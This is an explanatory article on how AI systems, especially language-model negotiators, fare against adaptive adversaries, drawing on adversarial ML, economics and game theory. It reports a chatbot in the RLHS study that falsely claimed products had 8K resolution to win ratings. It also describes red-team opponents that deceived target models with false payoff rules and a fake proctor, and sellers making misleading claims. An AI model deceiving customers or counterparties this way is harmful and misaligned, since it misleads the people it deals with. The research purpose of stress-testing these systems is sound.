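# Robustness of AI systems against adaptive adversaries in markets and politics

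## What an adaptive adversary is and why ordinary tests miss it

An adaptive adversary is an opponent who observes a system's behaviour and changes tactics to profit from it. Suppose an AI program buys supplies for a company and accepts any plausible excuse for a high price, such as a shortage or a rise in freight costs. Honest sellers give the excuse only when it is true, so the program pays them fair prices and keeps the company supplied. Once one seller notices that the program accepts the excuse even when it is false, the company overpays on every order from that seller.

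The program behaves the same before and after the seller changes, and no test with honest sellers could have measured the damage.

Spammers were adapting to filters before today's language models existed. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017) describes an arms race in which spammers misspell the words that filters look for, designers retrain the filters on the new messages, and spammers change tactics again. Companies and public bodies now use AI systems to spend budgets, set prices and judge claims, so many more people have a reason to look for new ways to fool them.

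The buying program is an agent, an AI system that takes actions, such as sending offers or paying, rather than only answering questions. Its outside option is what the company gets if the program turns down a deal. Surplus is what a party gains from a deal beyond its costs or its outside option. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) uses the example of a kilogram of rice that the buyer could get elsewhere for $2.00 and the seller could sell elsewhere for $1.00. At $1.50, each side has a surplus of 50 cents. At $2.20, the buyer's surplus is minus 20 cents, and the buyer should have turned down the deal.

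Their experiments also suggest that the seller in the opening case has to be skilled at bargaining. They had language models bargain over groceries for up to six rounds. When only the seller knew both sides' limits, sellers regularly made misleading claims but took only 28 to 42 per cent of the available surplus. The researchers then trained a smaller model as a seller, rewarding it only for its own profit, and left the buyer unchanged. In one of two versions of the training, the average price ended above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on average. This was one small model in a simple game, but testing the buyer only against untrained sellers would have missed the weakness.

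### Noise, drift and fixed lists of attacks

A good score under random noise is weak evidence that a system will withstand an opponent. A blurred scan or a mistyped address may cause an error, but nothing steers it towards the input that does most harm. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) quantifies the difference for linear classifiers, which sort inputs by a weighted sum of their features. A change aimed along the weights shifts that sum more than any other change of the same size. A random change of that size shifts it roughly 1/√d as much, where d is the number of features, because most of the small pushes cancel. With 10,000 features, noise has to be about 100 times as large as a well-aimed change (give or take a constant factor) to flip the decision. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends the comparison to nonlinear classifiers.

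Data also changes without an adversary. Tastes shift, fuel prices rise, and a system that learned from last year's records starts to make mistakes. Unlike an adversary's actions, this drift would happen whatever the system did. Testers usually hold back part of the collected data and measure performance on it, which assumes that the data in use will follow the same distribution. Both drift and adversaries break this assumption. According to Biggio and colleagues, testers ask how fast a system recovers from drift, but they need to work out an adversary's likely attacks before anyone uses the system. For this, Biggio and colleagues describe the adversary by her goal, her knowledge of the system and her ability to alter what it receives. The dishonest supplier wants a higher price, knows from her records which offers went through, and can write whatever she likes in a message.

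*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) defines the distinction between oblivious and adaptive adversaries mathematically. A player picks an action in each of T rounds and suffers a loss between 0 and 1. An oblivious adversary sets losses that depend only on the current action, while an adaptive adversary's losses may also depend on the player's earlier actions. Researchers usually measure the player's regret, which compares its total loss with what some other fixed action would have lost against the same sequence of losses. This comparison stops making sense against an adaptive adversary, because a different action would have led the adversary to set different losses.

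Their proof uses a simple opponent. The player loses nothing in the first round. If its first action was y, it loses 1 in every later round whatever it does; otherwise it keeps losing nothing. A player who opened with y loses almost the maximum, yet its regret is zero, because no other action would have reduced its loss in any later round. A supplier acts similarly if it decides from a buyer's first order that the buyer is a weak negotiator and overcharges from then on. Arora and colleagues propose policy regret instead, which compares the player's loss with the loss it would have had if it had played the best fixed action from the start and the adversary had reacted to that. They show that for any algorithm, some adaptive adversary makes policy regret grow in proportion to T. The result is less severe if the adversary can remember only a limited number of past moves.

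Developers often test security with a fixed list of attacks. This is a static test, meaning that someone chose its questions, attacks or opponents before examining the system. In an adaptive test, the tester optimises the opponent against the particular system being tested. In the terms of *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), a high score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) corresponds to an attacker whose capabilities never change. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets a stricter standard, in which the attacker builds the attack after the designers have fully specified the defence, and starts again if they change the defence. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) points out that "adaptive" can mean either knowing how a defence works or adjusting tactics from feedback. In commerce the feedback probably matters more, because a seller can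 rarely read an AI buyer's code but sees every offer the buyer accepts.

Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, tested the same systems against a fixed opponent and an adaptive one. In their game, two players divide 100 units. Each has a private cost of 30, which leaves 40 units of surplus to share, and both get zero if they fail to agree. With its starting instructions, the opponent (itself a language model) earned about 20 against each of six target models, an even split. Then a search program wrote variants of the opponent's instructions, played each variant against the target, kept those that earned most, and repeated. The program used only the profit figure to guide its search, with no catalogue of attacks and no judge reading transcripts.

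After the search, the opponent averaged between 39 and 65 units, depending on the target. The 65 came against GPT-OSS-120B, which accepted 5 units when its cost was 30, losing 25 units per game when it could have refused and lost nothing. Each average is based on 20 games, and the games are far simpler than a real negotiation. Still, games against the starting opponent showed no sign of the problem.

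Adaptive tests also have a weakness, because their results depend on how hard the attacker tried. A pass shows only that a particular attacker found no successful attack with a given amount of effort. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) therefore treats the attacker model, the state of the interaction and the search budget as part of the measurement.

### Cooperative data

One possible reason a capable model would accept 5 units when it needs 30 is that it was trained on cooperative data, meaning training material or ratings from interactions in which nobody gains by making the system fail. The term covers three different things.

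Records of good-faith exchanges are the plainest example of data without adaptive adversaries. In *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic let language-model agents trade the belongings of 69 employees, and the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The participants were colleagues, and Anthropic notes that it did not make the market especially adversarial. A system that learned from logs like these would learn that stated reasons are usually true. Simulated users have the same bias. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) reports that the simulators developers use to train and test agents tend to show only cooperative behaviour, and that leading agents did markedly worse once simulated users became impatient, went off topic, left sentences unfinished or asked for unavailable services. Even these difficult users gained nothing when the agent failed.

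Ratings are also cooperative, though less obviously. Preference training adjusts a language model towards answers that human or AI raters prefer, and raters normally judge an answer before it has had any consequences. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect in a simulated shop where the chatbot could see the product details and the customer could not. As a small model trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose while the customer's real benefit fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. When raters saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating, satisfaction and benefit both rose. Another language model played the customers and raters in training, so the study is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is in commercial products.

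In a negotiation, the other side responds to a model's answer with its own move. In *Experts Have World Models. LLMs Have Word Models*, an opinion essay without experiments, Ankit argues that raters reward a polite and balanced message without seeing what it reveals to a counterparty about the sender's leverage. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) similarly claims that preference training for politeness and cooperation leaves models acting as sellers prone to poor concessions when they should be finding out which buyer would pay more. The explanation is plausible, but neither work isolates the effect of preference training from that of everything else that goes into a model.

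Benchmark questions don't adapt to the model being tested. An algebra problem gets no harder once a model has learned to solve it, and nobody rewrites it to exploit the model's shortcuts, so practice on such questions produces lasting gains. An adaptive adversary changes tactics when one fails. For example, a seller whose excuse stops working tries another. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats robustness against an adversary as a measure of progress separate from ordinary performance, and a model's score on fixed questions can rise without its robustness improving.

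One possible remedy is self-play, which means training a system against copies of itself so that its opponent improves whenever it does. The results depend on the game. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained one model as both buyer and seller, deals came to favour the seller rather than settling on an even split. More negotiations also failed, which in some conditions destroyed up to 14 per cent of the available surplus.

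### What markets and politics share

Private information is the most familiar feature. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes a buyer who hopes to pay $500 but would go to $1,000. The buyer's agent needs the higher figure to know when to walk away, but a seller's agent that learned it would know exactly how much to ask. A party negotiating a coalition similarly keeps secret what it would concede if pressed. A benchmark question, by contrast, usually contains everything needed to answer it.

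Adversaries in markets and politics also gain from causing errors. In a market, the buyer's overpayment is the seller's income. The simulated sellers in *EvoEmo* (2025) competed only on payoff, such as the final sale price, so a false claim about another interested buyer counts as a good move if it raises the price. In politics, a campaign benefits when a moderation system lets its false story through or takes down a rival's true one. By contrast, much early research on attacks concerned self-driving cars, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* concedes that real adversaries may have little financial reason to harm them.

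A counterparty that deals with an AI system repeatedly can probe it. It can open with an absurd price or invent a deadline, watch the reaction, and use what it learned the next time. Ankit argues that telling a model to bargain aggressively does not prevent this, because the model will follow the instruction consistently and an observant human can learn the pattern. Where many customers run the same model, a trick that works on one agent may well work on the rest.

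A benchmark's rules are also fixed before the test begins. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, opponents often attacked the target's understanding of the rules. One told the target that the payoff formula was reversed, so that a small share was really a large one. Another, in an auction, posed as a proctor and announced that the system would cut any bid above 3 to zero. These opponents lied about rules that stayed fixed, but in markets and politics the rules themselves change. Firms lobby over them, parties go to court over who may vote and how officials count the ballots, and people change their behavior to satisfy whatever rule a decision system applies.

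### Money and disputed scores

Systems are easier to test in markets because both sides can usually count the result in money. The search that Wang and colleagues ran works only because each game ends in a number. In markets, some errors also lose money quickly. A trading program that offers shares too cheaply will find buyers within moments, and its owner will see the loss.

Other errors go unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic secretly gave some participants in its market a weaker model. The median price was $12, and the same item sold for $3.64 more on average when the stronger model was the seller. Yet people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically. A buyer who overpays by a few dollars each time may never find out.

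Political outcomes are slower to emerge than market outcomes, and people dispute them. It may take years to learn whether a concession in ceasefire talks was a mistake, and the government that made it and the opposition that attacked it will judge it differently. A tester optimising an opponent against a political system has to choose a proxy for success, such as votes, survey answers or the number of people who saw a post. That choice is also open to dispute, and an attack that changes the proxy may have no important political effect.

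Evidence on how AI systems cope with adaptive adversaries comes from very different kinds of research. Theoretical work can prove that a weakness exists under stated assumptions, including how much a prepared opponent could win from it (its exploitability), but not that anyone will find it. Go and poker programs have faced opponents built to beat them, under undisputed rules. Bargaining and auction experiments measure the losses, mostly in small games with invented money. Simulated markets and crises add more players, though most of them are usually models. Trials with real customers involve real goods and human ingenuity, but on a small scale. Records of deployed systems cover the highest stakes but rarely include a control group. Attempted repairs are informative mainly when the attacker can try again after the fix.

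There are three main views on the remedy. Some, including Ankit, think models lack training against opponents who react, probe and adapt. Others expect more capable models to close the gap. Anthropic's stronger model did obtain better prices, which gives this view some support, although nobody in that market had set out to exploit the model. A third group would rely on rules around the model, such as spending limits, human approval and legal liability, whatever the model has learned.

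## Theory of prediction when people respond to the rule

Lending models, spam filters, fraud detectors and bot detectors learn from records of past behaviour. Once such a system starts making decisions, people have a reason to behave differently. *Adversarial classification* (2018) describes how fraudsters may switch to many smaller transactions if a detector flags very large ones. Economists ran into the same problem in the 1970s, when governments tried to manage economies with statistical models.

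### Policy models and monetary targets

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas criticised the models that governments used to compare policies. These models predict the next state of the economy from its present state, the policy, random shocks and fixed parameters estimated from past data. The parameters summarise how people spend, invest and set prices. But these choices depend partly on the policy people expect, so a new policy changes the parameters. This argument became known as the Lucas critique.

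In one of his examples, suppliers see the price in their own market but not the general price level, and they produce more when prices are higher than they expected. Output then exceeds its trend by k(p − π), where p is actual inflation, π is the inflation suppliers expect and k is a positive constant. While π stays the same, higher inflation consistently goes with higher output in the records. A government that relied on this relationship and permanently raised inflation would raise output only until suppliers came to expect the higher rate. At that point π would have risen as much as p, and output would be back at its trend.

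Lucas accepted that the models of his day forecast well over short periods, but he argued that this success was no evidence about what would happen under a different policy. Similarly, a high score on past applications is weak evidence of how a lender's new approval rule will perform. Lucas also thought that people's responses become predictable only when they understand the policy, so a government that wants to forecast those responses has to announce its rules.

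Charles Goodhart, who advised the Bank of England on policy, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Takeda and Ueda's study of Japanese monetary data). According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned first-person post on a central-banking blog, central banks had chosen as targets the measures of money that seemed to have the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. Chance may explain part of this, since the measure that looks most stable in past data probably looks that way partly by luck.

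According to the same account, the law was a throwaway line based on limited observation. The account also adds a point missing from the Lucas critique, which is that authorities that set a target want to report success, so they may ignore manipulation they notice. A lender's sales staff would have a similar motive if their bonuses depended on how many loans they approved.

### A spam filter designed for spammers who adapt

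*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The ordinary filter is a naive Bayes classifier, which weights each word by how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the weights and blocks the message if the total is too high. The spammer loses some utility by changing words and gains a fixed amount if the message gets through. The spammer's best strategy is to find the set of changes that brings the total below the limit with the smallest loss, and to make them only if that loss is less than the gain.

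In the simplest experiment, the spammer gained 20 units for getting a message through and lost one unit for each word added, so adding up to about 20 words was worthwhile. The data consisted of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages in their original form and all 481 after the spammer added words typical of legitimate mail.

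The researchers then built a second filter, which calculates the probability that a message is disguised spam. It missed 93 of the altered messages, about as many as the ordinary filter had missed before the spam was disguised, and it blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the new one missed 164.

These results rest on generous assumptions. Both sides had complete information about each other's costs, and the spammer assumed that the filter took no account of disguises. When the two sides took turns in the word-adding game, they never settled into stable strategies. The spammer added words typical of legitimate mail, and the retrained filter treated those words as signs of spam. The spammer then stopped using them, the filter's next version no longer penalised them, and they became useful again.

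Keeping a filter secret is a weak defence. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, call it unrealistic to assume that attackers know the filter perfectly, but they present efficient methods for learning enough about a linear classifier to attack it.

### Strategic classification and the loan example

A lender and a creditworthy applicant both gain when the lender makes the right decision, whereas a spammer gains only when the filter makes a mistake. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) presents a game for cases like lending. Strategic classification is prediction in which the people being judged change their features to get a better decision. In the paper's opening example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well, so it uses the number of books to select pupils. Parents can respond by filling the attic with books nobody reads.

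The institution publishes its rule first, and each person then decides whether to change their features, at a cost that both sides know. A person's best response (the strategy that earns most against a known opponent) is to make a change only if it turns a rejection into an approval and costs less than the approval is worth. The institution wants to judge people correctly on their original features.

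Suppose that applicants' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that those at 60 or above deserve a loan. In the old data everyone's score equals their quality, so a lender who approves scores of 60 or above makes no mistakes. Inflating a score costs one unit per point, and approval is worth 10 units. Once the lender publishes the threshold, everyone with a quality between 50 and 60 raises their score to 60 and gets a loan, so the lender now misjudges 10 per cent of all applicants.

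Raising the threshold to 70 restores accuracy, because applicants with a quality above 60 can inflate their scores enough to reach it and those below cannot. But a quarter of the deserving applicants, those between 60 and 70, must now inflate their scores by an average of 5 points to get a loan. An applicant with a quality of 65 who refuses to exaggerate is denied one. The total amount of faking is the same as before, but deserving applicants now do all of it.

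In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018), Milli and colleagues study the burden that institutions impose when they pursue accuracy in this way. A lender could compromise on a threshold of 65, which misjudges 5 per cent of applicants but requires only those between 60 and 65 to inflate their scores. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) offers a training method that lets an institution control this kind of trade-off between accuracy and social effects.

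The burden can also fall unequally. If members of one group need 2.5 units instead of one to fake each point, they can add only 4 points. The lender's threshold of 70, though the same for everyone, then turns away deserving people from that group only, those with a quality between 60 and 66.

The lender could instead make faking riskier. The full title of *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies this lever as audit risk. In the loan example, if the lender checks some applications and an applicant who fakes faces an expected penalty of 6 units, it is worth faking at most 4 points. With the threshold back at 60, the lender misjudges 4 per cent of applicants, and nobody who deserves a loan has to fake anything. But the lender has to pay for the checks, and they have to be good enough to tell a false score from a true one.

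With a single score, the lender only has to choose a threshold. Hardt and colleagues show that some problems with many features are nearly as simple. Suppose each combination of features has a number, and moving to a combination with a higher number takes effort equal to the difference. Then a threshold on that number works as well as any more complicated rule. They give an efficient algorithm that learns a near-optimal threshold from examples.

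With less regular costs, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no efficient algorithm can always find even a locally optimal rule (roughly, one that no small change would improve) unless the problem classes P and PLS are the same, which most theorists doubt. These are worst-case results, so a lender with a handful of features may still find a good rule.

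### Retraining on data the rule has changed

In practice, many institutions simply retrain on new data. Suppose the lender eventually learns which applicants deserved a loan, and switches to a different whole-number threshold whenever that threshold would have made fewer mistakes on the latest applications. It starts at 60 and finds that nearly everyone who scored exactly 60 did not deserve a loan, so it moves to 61. Applicants then inflate their scores to 61, and the lender raises the threshold again.

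The threshold rises gradually to 65 and stops. Half of the people who inflate their scores to reach it now deserve a loan, so the lender sees no reason in the data to reject them all. The lender still misjudges 5 per cent of applicants, although a threshold of 70 would eliminate every mistake.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide a general theory of this process. They call a prediction performative when acting on it changes the data. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky may charge a high interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. In their notation, θ stands for the model's parameters, such as the lender's threshold, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using that model. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on one person, where z contains the person's features and outcome. The performative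 risk is the average loss on the data that the model brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss on the data its own use produces, so retraining returns the same model. In the loan example, a threshold of 65 is stable, but 70 is optimal. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains stability as meaning that the data a model induces cannot refute its optimality. A lender that tested its threshold of 65 on recent applications would therefore find nothing to improve. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal, and identify conditions under which an institution can minimise performative risk directly.

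The optimal model isn't always the most truthful one. Perdomo and colleagues consider a biased coin with a feature X that is either 1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where μ is the effect of the feature and ε is the effect of the prediction on the outcome. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), while the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

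If μ and ε are both 0.2 and X is 1, the stable model predicts a 75 per cent chance of heads, which is correct. The optimal model predicts 83 per cent when the true chance is 77 per cent. It still has a lower average squared error (0.183 against 0.188), because its exaggerated prediction makes the coin more predictable. A bank that minimised performative risk might similarly push risky borrowers towards default if that made its predictions more reliable.

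### When retraining converges

Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on three quantities. The sensitivity ε is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in θ. Perdomo and colleagues measure this shift by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. The strong convexity γ is the least curvature of the loss as θ varies, so a high γ means the loss rises steeply on either side of the best model. The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when θ or the data change.

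Retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. If θ changes by Δ, the data shift by at most εΔ, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βεΔ. Because the loss curves by at least γ, the best model for the new data moves by at most βεΔ/γ. When ε is below γ/β, this is less than Δ, so each round of retraining changes the model less than the one before.

When the condition fails, retraining may cycle or move away from a stable point. Suppose a bank predicts how many frauds it will face each day on its phone line and assigns staff accordingly. Without checks there would be 30 frauds a day, and each predicted fraud leads to enough checking to deter k frauds. If the bank predicts θ frauds, the actual number is 30 − kθ. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is k < 1.

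When k is 0.5, a first prediction of 30 is followed by 15, 22.5 and 18.75, and the predictions settle at 20. When k is 1, they alternate between 30 and 0 forever. When k is 1.5, a prediction of 12 would be exactly right, but a bank that starts at 14 then predicts 9, 16.5 and about 5, moving further from 12 each time.

Many practical systems do not meet the theorem's conditions. The lender in the loan example counts mistakes, and that count jumps as the threshold moves, so it is neither smooth nor strongly convex. A neural network's loss is also generally not strongly convex in its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore lets the data depend on a network's predictions rather than directly on its parameters. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) keeps the original conditions and develops methods of statistical inference for models that are repeatedly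 retrained.

### Faking and improving

If applicants paid off debts or found steadier work instead of spending the same effort on faking their scores, the lender should keep the threshold at 60 rather than raise it to 70 as in the earlier example. Applicants between 50 and 60 would raise their real quality to 60 and deserve their loans. The lender would make no mistakes, and a threshold of 70 would only add costs. But the lender couldn't tell from the scores whether applicants had improved or faked, and would have to wait for repayments to find out.

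Hardt and colleagues leave improvement out, because they judge accuracy by people's original features. If someone rises from 55 to 60 through real effort and the lender approves the loan, the approval still counts as a mistake. Perdomo and colleagues can represent improvement, since D(θ) includes both features and outcomes, but the institution has to find out how its rule affects both. That requires knowing what causes repayment, and a feature that predicts repayment may not cause it. For example, a child might become a better student by reading books, but not just because a parent buys them.

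### Unknown costs, imperfect reasoning and new tactics

A lender rarely knows what it costs an applicant to fake a document, so its estimate may be wrong. Hardt and colleagues tested how much such errors matter, using review spam from the Brazilian social network Apontador. Their method did better than a standard classifier even when their estimate of the spammers' costs was considerably wrong and there was only a little gaming. However, they modelled the spammers' responses rather than observing them. The loan example also assumes a fixed pool of applicants, but a lender that is easy to fool would attract more people who intend to fool it, a form of adverse selection.

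People also reason less perfectly than these games assume. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, accepts that people won't make the same systematic error for ever, but calls it ridiculous to assume everyone knows the true model of the world. He argues that people learn from one another, which can lead to herding and sudden shifts in behaviour. A lender might therefore see no faking for months, then a lot once someone shares a working trick. Perdomo and colleagues rule out this kind of learning by assuming that the same model always produces the same data.

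The theory's most serious limit with adaptive adversaries is probably that it assumes a fixed list of features they can manipulate. Dalvi and colleagues allowed their spammer to add words or swap synonyms, but real spammers also found other tricks, such as breaking up words with punctuation. An opponent negotiating with a language model has even more freedom, because any sentence is a possible move. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, there was a lie about the payoff formula, which a designer would have missed after listing prices, deadlines and excuses as the features an opponent could manipulate.

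## Theory of play: why a system trained on cooperation can be exploited

A designer can't list every lie an opponent might tell. Game theorists instead assume that the opponent finds the most profitable move the rules allow, then work out how much a strategy loses to that opponent. For simple games, they can calculate this loss exactly.

A strategy is a plan for every situation a player may face, and it can include choosing at random with fixed probabilities. An equilibrium strategy belongs to a set of strategies, one per player, in which nobody gains by changing their own strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's winnings are the other's losses, exploitability is how much more an opponent who plays a best response (the most profitable reply) wins from a strategy than from an equilibrium strategy. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017)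 gives the formula:

exp(σ) = u(σ*) − u(σ, BR(σ)).

Here σ is the player's strategy and BR(σ) is the opponent's best response to it. The first term is what the player earns when both sides play equilibrium strategies, and the second is what the player earns against the best response.

### A betting game

Suppose there is a pot of 1 unit and a bettor whose hand wins half the time. The bettor looks at the hand and may bet 1 unit. The other player can't see the hand, and either calls (matches the bet) or folds (gives up the pot). If the other player calls, the bettor gains 2 units with a winning hand and loses 1 with a losing hand. If the other player folds, the bettor takes the pot with either hand. A bettor who doesn't bet a losing hand wins nothing. The bettor always bets a winning hand, since betting never earns less than not betting.

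A player who folds to every bet is trusting the bettor to bet only with a winning hand. The table shows how much the player gives up per hand on average.

| Policy | Bettor never bluffs | Bettor adapts | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Call half the time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Always call | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Against a bettor who never bluffs, a player who trusts every bet and folds loses less than one who calls half the time. The bettor bets on half the hands. Always folding gives up the one-unit pot on those hands, for an average loss of 0.50 units per hand dealt. Calling half the time loses an average of 1.5 units on the same hands, or 0.75 units per hand dealt.

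Once the bettor notices that a player always folds, they bet every hand and take the pot each time. Against a player who calls at random half the time, a bluff wins 1 unit as often as it loses 1, so the bettor gains nothing by bluffing. Against a player who always calls, the bettor stops bluffing and collects 2 units on every winning hand, so a player who suspects every bet loses as much overall as one who trusts every bet and folds.

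The equilibrium policy is to call half the time. In equilibrium, the bettor bluffs with half of the losing hands, so one bet in three is a bluff and the player loses the same amount by calling as by folding.

The calls have to be random. If the player called on every second hand, a bettor who spotted the pattern would bluff only on the other hands, and the player would concede 1.00 again.

Always folding is the best response to honest bettors, so a test against them would rank that strategy first. *StratFormer* (2026) warns that a best response to a fixed opponent can become highly exploitable if the model of that opponent is wrong. Training on cooperative data carries the same risk because it adapts a system to whatever works on honest people.

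Trusting the bettors may still be a sensible gamble. If fewer than half of them adapt, always folding concedes less on average than the equilibrium policy. But the share who adapt won't stay fixed, because a player who always folds makes bluffing profitable. A player can also compromise between the two policies. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) compares a strategy's gain, which is what it earns above the value of the game against an expected opponent, with its exploitability. A player who calls 40 per cent of the time concedes 0.70 to an honest bettor and 0.80 to one who adapts, so the gain and the exploitability are both 0.05.

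### The argument that language models are easy to read

In an essay from February 2026, Ankit in effect treats language models as the player who always folds. In his example, a new employee asks ChatGPT to write a message asking an overloaded designer to review some mockups. The draft is polite and says there is no rush. A friend from another profession approves of it, but an experienced colleague objects that the designer will take "no rush" as permission to put the request off. The colleague suggests asking for 15 minutes before Friday to solve a specific problem.

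According to Ankit, raters judge a model's answers as the friend did, so the model becomes agreeable. Because it is agreeable with everyone, it is also predictable. A counterparty could open with an extreme price and expect the model to accommodate it, leave terms vague and expect a charitable reading, or bluff and expect to be believed.

Ankit thinks a model has to do four things to hold its own:

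1. Notice that the situation is strategic, even when everyone is polite.
2. Identify the parties and what each of them wants.
3. Simulate how they will interpret a move and react to it.
4. Choose an action that holds up across the plausible reactions.

He accepts that good instructions can get a model through the last three. He thinks the first is the obstacle, because a model has no built-in way to tell a cooperative task from one that only looks cooperative.

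Ankit also claims that greater intelligence alone won't help, whether it comes from more data, larger models or longer reasoning, because the knowledge a negotiator needs comes from outcomes that nobody wrote down. An investor's published thesis, for example, leaves out the size of the position, the timing of the trades and what the investor would do if proved wrong. He contrasts this with chess and Go, where both players see the whole board and the best move doesn't depend on who the opponent is. His point about the best move holds for perfect play, but an imperfect program may still make errors that a prepared opponent can find.

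The betting game supports one step of this argument, since ratings collected among honest bettors would favour folding. It also counts against another step, because a model that reasoned well enough could work out the equilibrium policy from the rules without ever having been bluffed. Real negotiations rarely have complete rules, so it is unclear how far reasoning alone would get a model in them. Finding out whether preference training makes models agreeable in the first place requires experiments.

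### Evidence on preference training and agreeableness

Some support comes from research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to match what the other person believes or wants. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) cites earlier findings that sycophancy arises partly because raters favour agreeable answers. It suggests this as a possible explanation for the premature concessions in its own negotiation tests.

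A more direct test compares versions of a model from before and after the training. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) did this in *Coopshift* with seven families of small open models. Each family had a base version trained mainly to predict text, a second version further trained on example answers, and a third that also had preference or reward training. Copies of the same version played one another for 200 rounds in games where cooperation benefits the group but lowers or risks the individual's payoff.

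When players could see the last 40 rounds, the second and third versions cooperated less than the base version, on average, in all six games that offered a choice between two actions. In one of these games, a player can give up some of its own payoff to give the others a larger total benefit. The base models did so in about 54 per cent of decisions, the second versions in about 14 per cent and the third in about 10 per cent. These results suggest that preference training does not simply make models agreeable, since the third version should then have cooperated most.

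This doesn't show that base models are generous. Their rate in that game hardly changed when the benefit to others more than doubled, so they may have been choosing almost at random. The experiment also measured cooperation, not exploitability, because the players were copies of one another rather than adversaries.

The result also depended on whether the game was repeated. In a single decision about paying into a shared pool, the third version contributed about 9 percentage points more often than the second, but this lead disappeared in repeated play. The size of the effect varied widely between model families. A tester who used only single decisions could have concluded that preference training had made the models more cooperative.

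Recent commercial models do not cooperate readily when a task is presented as a game. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on four social dilemmas. In one of them, the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and the other player earns 0. In one-shot games, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the four games.

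However, the instructions set out the payoffs and told each model to maximise its own points, so the models did not have to meet Ankit's first requirement themselves. A supplier's friendly email comes with no payoff table, so a model that defects reliably in the laboratory may still take the email at face value.

The models also differ too much for preference training to be the whole explanation. *M-CARE* (2026) reports that two small models, Mistral 7B and EXAONE 3.5 8B, cooperated in every round of ten matches each, whereas with Llama 3.1 8B both players cooperated in only 53 per cent of rounds. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 leading models on 38 games and found differences between developers and between generations of models.

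Ankit's third requirement, anticipating how others will react, has stronger evidence. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested how well 120 pairs of models, each a base model and its aligned version, predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons.

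The trained models predicted moves better in one-shot games and in the opening rounds of longer ones, when players had no history to react to. Shapira and colleagues infer that training shifts a model's predictions towards how people ought to behave and away from the bluffing and retaliation that develop over several rounds. A prompt with a selfish persona didn't close the gap, which was wider among larger models. Both results fit Ankit's doubts about instructions and scale. But the models were predicting moves rather than making them, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of preference training from those of training on example answers.

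### Objections to the argument

Ankit proposes grading a model on what happens after its move. He concedes that this is difficult, because nobody knows whether an email was right until the negotiation closes. Simulated negotiations close within minutes, and several research groups have used them to provide the feedback he says is missing.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer this way. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model towards the actions that earn it higher rewards. With a budget B, a seller's cost C and a final price P, the reward for a deal was

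R = (B − P) / |B − C|.

The buyer's reward depended on the outcome of the negotiation, and nobody rated the wording. When a deal could benefit both sides, the buyer earned 1 for pushing the price down to the seller's cost and 0 for spending its whole budget. Failing to agree also earned 0, and offering more than the budget ended the negotiation with a reward of −1.

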